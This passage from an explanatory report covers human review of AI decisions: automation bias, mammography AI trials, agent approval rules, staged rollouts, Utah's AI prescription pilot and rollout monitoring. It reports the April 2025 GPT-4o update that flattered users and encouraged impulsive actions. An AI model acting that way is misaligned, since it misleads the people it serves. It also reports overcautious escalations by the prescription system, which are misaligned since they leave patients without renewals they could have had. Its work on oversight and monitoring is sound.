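The refund example has assumed so far that reviewers get 2% of cases wrong. This is realistic only if they look into each request and reach their own decision. Suppose each deferred request arrives with the assistant's proposed decision, and reviewers accept a share *a* of these proposals without checking them. The proposals are wrong for 600 of the 3,000 deferred requests, while reviewers who check everything make 60 mistakes. The number of wrong decisions is then

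600 × a + 60 × (1 − a).

If reviewers accept 30% of the proposals unchecked, they make 222 mistakes instead of 60, and the retailer's total weekly cost rises from 45,000 to 61,200. If they accept more than two-thirds unchecked, it is cheaper to let the assistant decide everything.

### What reviewers need

Deferral reduces errors only if reviewers can reach a different decision from the system's and have good reasons for it. To do this, they need time, information, authority and skill.

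At six minutes each, 3,000 reviews a week take 300 hours, which keeps eight full-time reviewers busy. If two are ill, the other six must spend less than five minutes on each request to keep up. Reviewers also need information that the assistant lacked or misread, such as the courier's delivery record. If they see only the assistant's summary of a claim, they can't tell what it leaves out.

Small details of the workflow can undermine a reviewer's authority. If accepting a proposal takes one click but overturning it requires a written explanation to a manager, a reviewer in a hurry will accept it. Reviewers also have to do better than the assistant on the hard claims it defers, and a good record on easy claims doesn't guarantee that they will.

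Even reviewers with all of these may trust the system too much or too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines *automation bias* as giving an AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, and *automation neglect* as giving it too little. *Approval fatigue* is a loss of attention that sets in when people receive many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. It doesn't depend on trust, since a reviewer who distrusts the assistant may still approve the two-hundredth request of the day without reading it. Showing reviewers the assistant's mistakes may reduce automation bias, but the way to reduce approval fatigue is to send them fewer requests.

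### Breast cancer screening

Some of the best evidence on sharing cases between AI and people comes from mammography. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every woman's images, although most show no sign of cancer.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of the same software in Norway. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. It never cleared a woman alone, so its coverage, in the sense used here, was zero.

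In one trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A higher detection rate isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, was therefore a more useful test. These are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

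*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's protocol allowed an increase of up to 20%, and AI-supported reading met that requirement because the whole confidence interval lies below the limit. But the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so it doesn't prove that AI support prevents interval cancers.

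Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening and the rest from the lower rate of interval cancers, so the gain doesn't rule out overdiagnosis. The position paper is more optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

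PRAIM, a larger study in Germany, was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each chose whether to use software with AI support. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it. The software treated their examinations in three ways:

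| AI result | Share of examinations | What a radiologist using the software saw | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag before reading | 16 seconds |
| Uncertain | 39.1% | No AI result | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | An alert, but only after judging the images unsuspicious | 99 seconds |

The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Overall, radiologists using AI support detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

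These rates depend heavily on a statistical correction. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" with the AI software and switched to other software for the rest, which left more difficult cases in the comparison group. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 with AI support and 6.0 without it, and the recall rate was also higher with AI support. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's result and for which radiologists read the images, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no remaining bias. The evidence is still weaker than a randomised trial would provide. In addition, more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive.

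Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal"; the study did not measure an actual reduction in workload. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. Among the 154,891 examinations with this tag in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. Reading all these examinations once, at the average of 39 seconds each, would take nearly 1,700 hours. A screening programme that let the AI clear these women without a radiologist would save that time and avoid many false alarms, but would miss some or all of the 20 cancers.

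### Learning which cases to defer

CoDoC, a system from Google, does let the AI decide some cases alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. It works with an existing diagnostic AI and does not change it:

1. Developers collect past cases with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis.
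2. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score. Few of the cases are cancers, so it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores to reduce the effect of chance.
3. It finds the range of scores in which clinicians do better than the AI.
4. It defers new cases in that range to clinicians, who don't see the AI's result. The AI decides the rest, whether they look normal or suspicious.

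Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on records of 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom about 16 per 1,000 had cancer within 39 months. The table converts their results into cases per 1,000 women. CoDoC appears twice because its developers can set it to favour fewer false alarms or more detected cancers.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10.4 | 60 |
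| Double reading by radiologists | 10.8 | 38 |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 10.9 | 31 |
| CoDoC, set for more detected cancers | 11.4 | 48 |

CoDoC's first setting did at least as well as double reading on both measures and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although their specificities imply about 20%. For every 2,000 women, the second setting finds about one more cancer but produces about 20 more false alarms. They count this as an improvement because they accept a drop in specificity of up to 5 percentage points. The people running a screening programme might disagree, since even a 1-point drop means about 10 more false alarms for every 1,000 women.

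The test used readings that radiologists had already made, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. Radiologists who received only the deferred cases might read them differently from radiologists who saw them among hundreds of easy ones. CoDoC also can't make up for uninformative scores. In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no deferral rule based on their scores would have helped significantly.

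### Why people with AI often do worse than AI alone

Experiments on people working with AI give a less favourable picture. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (standard deviations allow comparison across very different tasks). An organisation interested only in the measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone.

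The outcome depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for three different tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
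| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers may judge this poorly on cases that the system handles better than they do. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average can't predict how well a particular arrangement will work.

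Agarwal and colleagues studied how experts use an AI's predictions by having 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They compared the results with diagnoses from five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, and their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident but got worse when it was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their diagnoses.

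Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose the chance of disease is 50% before anyone examines the X-ray. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also reports 80%, because of the same shadow. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But the chance is still 80%, because the AI's prediction adds no new evidence. Giving the AI too little weight only partly corrects the mistake. If she gives its evidence half its proper weight, by taking the square root of its odds, she gets 8 to 1, or 89%.

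A refund reviewer can make the same mistake by treating the assistant's agreement as confirmation when both relied on the same photograph. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Their experiment used an AI from 2019, so the share of cases each should handle may have changed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment, so organisations shouldn't assume that reviewers always trust AI too much.

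### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different baselines. MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists with and without AI support, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people do better with AI than without it. Neither screening study had a group in which the AI read every examination alone, so neither shows that the combination does better than the AI alone. CoDoC's test included that comparison and the combination did better, but the test used only old records.

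The division of work probably matters too. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. CoDoC instead gives each case to the AI or to clinicians, and MASAI used the AI to decide where a second reader was most useful. But there is little experimental evidence for dividing the work: Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The average gain was 0.22 (confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87).

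In PRAIM, the software also showed radiologists no result when the AI was uncertain, which is when AI predictions did harm in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. It held back its alerts until the radiologist had finished a first reading. These restrictions may have helped, but PRAIM had no comparison group of radiologists who saw every score from the start, so the study can't show how much difference they made.

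### Approving the actions of software agents

A software agent may take hundreds of actions during a task, and users often supervise it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

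Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

Approval fatigue could produce the same pattern. People tired of requests will turn them off, and may then interrupt more because the agent has gone further in the wrong direction. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions probably also trusted the agent most to begin with. To find out which kind of supervision is safer, Anthropic would need to compare how many harmful actions get through under each.

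The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval before an action. This suggests that the agent has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty, although Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

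Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions, and customers may have had safeguards that Anthropic couldn't see.

### Asking for consent according to the consequences

An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by basing them on an action's possible consequences. The system must get a person's consent for irreversible actions, however confident it is, but can carry out harmless or easily reversible ones without asking.

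This is compatible with the cost rule. That rule never sets the threshold above 98% if reviewers are wrong in 2% of cases, because it assumes the reviewer's decision replaces the assistant's. When the assistant needs a person's consent, a harmful action goes ahead only if the assistant proposes it and the person approves it.

Suppose the assistant can delete customer accounts, a wrong deletion costs 10,000, and 1% of its proposed deletions are wrong. Without review, the expected loss is 100 per proposal. Having a person check each proposal costs 6, and if that person misses 2% of the wrong ones, the expected loss from wrong deletions falls to 2. If automation bias or fatigue makes the person miss half of them, it falls only to 50. The person may also block some correct deletions, but the retailer can usually carry those out later.

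High confidence scores are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, the retailer would have to check thousands of deletions to show that mistakes are very rare. A rule based on consequences doesn't require that evidence before it can offer protection. The retailer might use these default permissions:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's order history | Nothing changes | Allow |
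| Issue store credit of up to 50 | Yes, until the customer spends it | Allow, with a daily limit |
| Send money to a bank account | Rarely | Ask a person |
| Delete a customer's account | No | Ask a person |
| Change its own permissions | Yes, but other actions may follow first | Block |

The daily limit is necessary because many small actions can add up to a large loss. An assistant that wrongly issued 1,000 credits of 50 would cost the retailer up to 50,000, even though each credit was small enough to allow.

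Rules like these could remove most requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions of its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask for consent about four times. The retailer can lower the number further by making more actions reversible, such as by holding payments for an hour before sending them or keeping deleted accounts for 30 days. These delays only help if somebody looks for mistakes during that time.

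Being able to interrupt an agent is not enough when the agent's actions are irreversible. A user who is watching can stop a long coding task that is going wrong, but the agent may send an email before the user has read its last message.

### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to test review is to *plant errors*, that is, to add cases whose proposed decision the organisation knows is wrong. Reviewers who check everything would miss about 2 in 100 planted errors, while the reviewers in the opening example, who accept 30% of proposals unchecked, would miss about 31. Planting 30 errors would usually be enough to show the difference. The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the retailer also has to stop that decision before it reaches a customer.

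The *overturn rate*, the share of proposals that reviewers reject, is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Careful reviewers would overturn about 21% of the assistant's proposals on deferred requests. If reviewers accepted 30% of proposals unchecked, the rate would drop to about 15%, but it would also drop if the assistant improved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes this problem in the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. In clinical use, disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off, which could reflect useful learning or automation bias. A high overturn rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing well either. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those rejections were right.

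*Blind second review* can help explain a change in the overturn rate. A second reviewer decides a random sample of deferred cases without seeing the assistant's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. If the assistant has improved, the second reviewers will agree with it more often. If they still disagree with 21% of its proposals while the first reviewers overturn only 15%, the first reviewers are probably accepting too much. A sample of 400 cases would cost 2,400 and estimate the second reviewers' disagreement rate to within about 4 percentage points. Someone should then settle the cases where the two reviewers disagree, since the second reviewer may be wrong.

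A growing backlog can give an earlier warning, because it pressures reviewers to hurry before any errors come to light. The retailer can compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in quiet and busy weeks. If the share drops once each reviewer has more than, say, 400 requests a week, that number limits how much the assistant may defer with the present staff. The retailer should also run this test at the workload expected in the next stage.

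Reviewers can also record a provisional decision before they see the assistant's proposal and explanation, much as radiologists in PRAIM read the images before an alert could appear. PRAIM's "normal" tags, however, were visible from the start, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias may have helped these tags reduce unnecessary recalls. Recording two decisions takes longer, so the retailer might do it only for a random sample of cases. It can then count how often reviewers change their minds and check which decision was right. If 45 of 60 changes correct a mistake and 15 introduce one, the proposals are helping. If those numbers are reversed, the retailer should stop showing the proposals to reviewers.

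## Widening use in stages

The retailer now has a threshold, a release gate and reviewers whose work it has tested. It can limit the harm from mistakes by letting the assistant's decisions reach customers gradually. The usual order is shadow mode, human review before every action, human review soon after the action, a canary release (the system handles a small share of cases without review), and then wider use with audits.

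### What each stage can reveal

In shadow mode, staff decide all 10,000 requests a week and the retailer records what the assistant would have done. This adds little work because staff are deciding the requests anyway. Within a week, the retailer can compare about 7,000 decisions the assistant would have made alone with the staff's decisions, and ask a second person to settle the disagreements. It also learns whether coverage on real requests is close to the 70% it expected.

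Shadow mode can't show how customers will respond. If the assistant approves almost any claim with a clear photograph, dishonest customers can discover this only once it makes real decisions. Shadow mode also works poorly for agents that take many steps. If an agent would have asked the customer a question but an employee paid the refund instead, nobody finds out what the agent would have done with the answer.

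When a reviewer has to approve every decision before it takes effect, the retailer sees for the first time how reviewers treat the assistant's proposals. But its count of the assistant's errors becomes less reliable, because it misses errors that reviewers approve without checking. If reviewers accept 30% of proposals unchecked, a true error rate of 6% looks like about 4%, which is under the retailer's limit of 5%. Blind second reviews correct for this undercount.

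In the next stage, decisions take effect at once and a person checks each one within, say, a day. The retailer now learns whether the payment system carries out the decisions properly, how customers react, and whether staff can undo a mistake. This stage suits only actions that the retailer can reverse in time, such as issuing store credit that customers rarely spend on the same day.

The canary release covers 500 requests a week. If the retailer picks them at random, the other 9,500 form a comparison group, and a difference in complaints or repeat purchases is probably due to the assistant. A canary group of employees or volunteers gives weaker evidence because they may behave differently from other customers. With 350 unaided decisions a week, a failure that happens once in 10,000 decisions would appear about once every 29 weeks. A small release also can't reveal problems that come with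 scale, such as an overloaded review team or a fraud that spreads once people hear that it works.

The retailer might set these rules in advance:

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | At most 38 of 1,000 decisions are wrong | Not applicable, but change the model or threshold if it fails |
| Review before every action | Reviewers catch at least 9 in 10 planted errors, and blind reviews confirm the error rate | Reviewers miss more planted errors than that |
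| Review soon afterwards | Staff undo every serious error in time | A serious error turns out to be irreversible |
| Canary, 500 requests a week | At most 12 of 400 unaided decisions are wrong | A serious error occurs, or monitoring raises an alarm |
| 2,000 requests, then 10,000 | Audits stay within the limit and the review queue stays short | An audit raises an alarm, or the queue exceeds the workload tested |

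A rollback prevents further mistakes but doesn't correct earlier ones. To correct those, the retailer needs a record of which version and threshold produced each decision, so that it can find the customers affected.

### The prescription pilot in Utah

Utah is testing a similar sequence with prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State law normally reserves this task for licensed practitioners, so in October 2025 the state agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against Doctronic for 12 months. The service opened to patients around the start of 2026.

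Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of their current medicine and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, then approves the renewal or escalates it to a physician. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, none of which are controlled substances.

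The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
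| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires physician review for the first 250 patients in total. Its drug list has nine classes, from heart drugs to vitamins, but the review plan doesn't mention them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. For phase two, the agreement requires physicians to check every decision, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check on 10% of cases.

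By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a serious error would be compatible with a rate as high as about 1.2%. If physicians reviewed 250 patients in each class, the retailer's kind of calculation would give that bound for every class. With 250 patients in total, each class averages 28, and 28 reviews without a serious error are compatible with a rate as high as about 10%. Each drug averages little more than one patient. This is a weak basis for judging a list that includes both folic acid and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

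The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system and how often pharmacists ask for a physician's opinion. It schedules reductions in review by phase but doesn't set results the system must achieve before each one. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it hasn't committed to doing so under any particular conditions.

### What the first months showed

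The state published results from the first five months in May 2026, when physicians were still approving every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 100 requests, that comes to:

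| The system's decision | Physician agreed | Physician didn't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 |

Doctronic has cited a higher figure, 97% agreement with doctors. This counts a recommendation as correct if either of two physicians found it appropriate. The second physician looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. If the system had been acting alone, between 3% and 9% of its renewals would have gone out against a physician's judgement, depending on which figure one uses.

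Those physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. A commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, makes the same point about escalation: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

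Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The state, however, said the overcaution that had been found was welcome in a new system and that it was in no rush to reduce it. Waiting is sensible, because a system tuned to escalate less would act on harder cases, and the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe it.

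### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that each renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

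The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that phase two would begin only after phase one had shown consistent safety. Several medical professionals had also examined the plan before launch. This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the board's objection to phase three, in which most renewals would involve no physician. The reply also mentions cancelling the pilot if it misses "safety benchmarks", but the agreement gives no numbers for them.

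The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was little evidence of benefits because the state had left most measurements of them to later phases.

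The board's criticism did change the pilot. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For certain blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal and a physician's visit at about 90 days. It also proposed blood tests for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

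The memo decided against requiring a video visit with a clinician or access to each patient's medical record, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and these are the people the service might help most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and ask those who decline for a reason. The memo partly justifies this by claiming that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That claim is hard to reconcile with the memo's own proposal for blood tests, or with the fact that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that, as Nonalgorithmic notes, needs blood tests for safe use.

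### The pilot at the end of 2026

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and it is unclear from November accounts whether it has since moved past that phase. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs. The original 12 months ended in late October and the service was still running, so the state appears to have granted the one extension the agreement allows.

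Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data published in October by the Utah broadcaster KUER and summarised by Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. That would be 0.6% if physicians reviewed all 2,317 requests, but more than 2% if they reviewed only those the AI completed. The state has begun its own review of the results with ten volunteer clinicians.

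The plan for phase three also has a weakness at these volumes. At about 257 requests a month, checking 10% means at most 26 reviews. If 1% of renewals contained a serious error, the reviewers would find none in three months out of four. A minimum number of reviews each month would give better protection than a percentage.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that Utah has since approved with phased review. In one, Nolla Health's system prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 in weekly reviews, then at least 10% each month. These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, but the likely harm is also smaller, mostly redness or peeling.

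The state also seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. According to HealthDay, the other two companies need regulators' written approval before they can reduce human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that separate agreements with two large health systems provide for third-party evaluators.

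### Why repeated looks mislead

A team that is widening a release wants to look at the results every day. Suppose the retailer compares a new version of the assistant with the old one, and the two are equally accurate. If the retailer runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate once, it has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If it runs the test after each fifth of the data and stops at the first alarm, that chance rises to about 14%, and with 20 looks it rises to about 25%.

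Five tests on separate data would give at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. The true figure is lower because each look includes the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. If the retailer plans exactly five looks, it can bring the overall rate back to 5% by using a stricter limit of about 1.6% at each look.

Monitoring usually has no fixed number of looks. A *sequential test* stays valid however often people check it. A simple version compares two explanations, such as an acceptable error rate of 3% and an unacceptable one of 6%. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every checked decision:

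- After an error, multiply by 0.06/0.03 = 2.
- After a correct decision, multiply by 0.94/0.97 = 0.969.

The ratio shows how many times more likely the results are if the error rate is 6% than if it is 3%. The retailer raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 3%, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the retailer checks it after every decision for years. With 12 errors in 210 decisions the ratio is about 8, so the retailer doesn't raise an alarm. With 14 errors in 210 it is about 35, so the retailer does.

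Uber uses a test of this family to monitor staged rollouts of changes to its apps, in a system its engineers described in *Under the Hood of Uber's Experimentation Platform* (2018). A change first goes to a small share of users. As that share grows, the system compares important measures for these users with those for everyone else. The test, called the *mixture sequential probability ratio test*, averages the ratio over many possible effect sizes because nobody knows in advance how much damage a faulty change would do.

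Uber's engineers also estimated the natural variation in the data using methods that keep related observations together, because multiple trips by the same rider are not independent evidence.

### When nobody checks the answers

In shadow mode, the retailer has a human decision for every request. At full scale, people decide only the 3,000 deferred requests, so nobody knows how many of the other 7,000 the assistant got wrong. This is called the *missing-label problem*, where a label is the correct answer to a case.

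Deferred requests can't be used to estimate the assistant's error rate on the requests it handles itself. They are harder for the assistant, and its error rate on them can stay the same while its error rate on the others rises. Complaints aren't a reliable measure either, because customers complain when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund but rarely when it wrongly pays one.

The retailer can watch for some warning signs without labels, such as changes in the mix of products, the length of messages, the average confidence score or the share of requests deferred. Such changes are a sign of *distribution shift*, meaning that the assistant is now receiving different cases from those in its tests. They appear quickly but are hard to interpret. If coverage rises from 70% to 80%, the claims may have become easier or the assistant may have become overconfident. If fraudsters start to send convincing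 fake photographs, the assistant may give their claims the same high scores as genuine ones, so nothing appears to change.

The retailer therefore needs an *audit sample*, drawn at random from the decisions that the assistant made alone. Auditors who pick suspicious cases will overestimate the error rate. The auditors should work blind, like the second reviewers. Auditing 3% of these decisions means checking 210 cases a week, at a cost of 1,260.

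Suppose the error rate rises from 3% to 6%. The expected number of errors in the weekly audit rises from 6.3 to 12.6, but the actual count varies by chance. The table shows how quickly the retailer would notice the change, depending on how many errors in a week trigger an alarm. It assumes that a second person has confirmed each error.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | False alarms while the rate is 3% | Rise noticed in the first week | Within two weeks | Within four weeks |
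|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | One in 19 weeks | 72% | 92% | 99% |
| 12 or more | One in 39 weeks | 61% | 85% | 98% |
| 13 or more | One in 87 weeks | 49% | 74% | 93% |

With the limit at 13, the retailer would notice the rise after two weeks on average. By then the assistant would have made about 420 more wrong decisions than usual, costing 42,000. Doubling the audit to 420 cases would catch the rise in the first week about three-quarters of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms. The larger audit would cost another 1,260 a week and shorten the average delay by about five days, so it would pay for itself only if such rises happened more than about once every 12 weeks.

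A weekly count ignores earlier weeks. Two weeks with 12 errors each wouldn't trigger a limit of 13, although 24 errors in 420 cases is strong evidence of a rise. The ratio from the sequential test would catch this, since 8 × 8 is well over 20. But after ten normal weeks the ratio would have fallen so low that a real rise would take about nine weeks to bring it up to 20. A *CUSUM chart*, a method from factory quality control, solves this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This changes the false alarm guarantee to an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms, if the retailer updates the chart once a week.

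An alarm doesn't always justify a complete rollback. At a 6% error rate, the assistant and reviewers together cost 66,000 a week, still less than the 80,000 for people alone. If the new errors are mostly in requests that scored just above the threshold, the retailer can raise the threshold while it looks for the cause. If the errors are spread over all scores, raising the threshold won't help much, and going back to an earlier version is safer.

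### Failures that small releases missed

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, passed a small release but still failed. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and on 28 April began a full rollback that took about a day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new version had done well in its standard tests and that the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to release the model based on the test and trial results. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable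 answers.

A larger trial wouldn't have prevented this. People often like flattery, so adding users would only have measured their approval more precisely, and approval was the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements were good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

Anthropic missed a different kind of problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how one fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. That fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, rising to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

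Anthropic had been releasing changes to small groups first, but its measurements weren't sensitive enough to catch faults that affected few requests. If a fault lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points on 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by only 0.08 points, which is almost undetectable. Yet some users were affected repeatedly, because the system tended to send their later requests to the same wrong servers. The company's tests also looked normal because Claude often recovered from single mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed problems. Anthropic responded by running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

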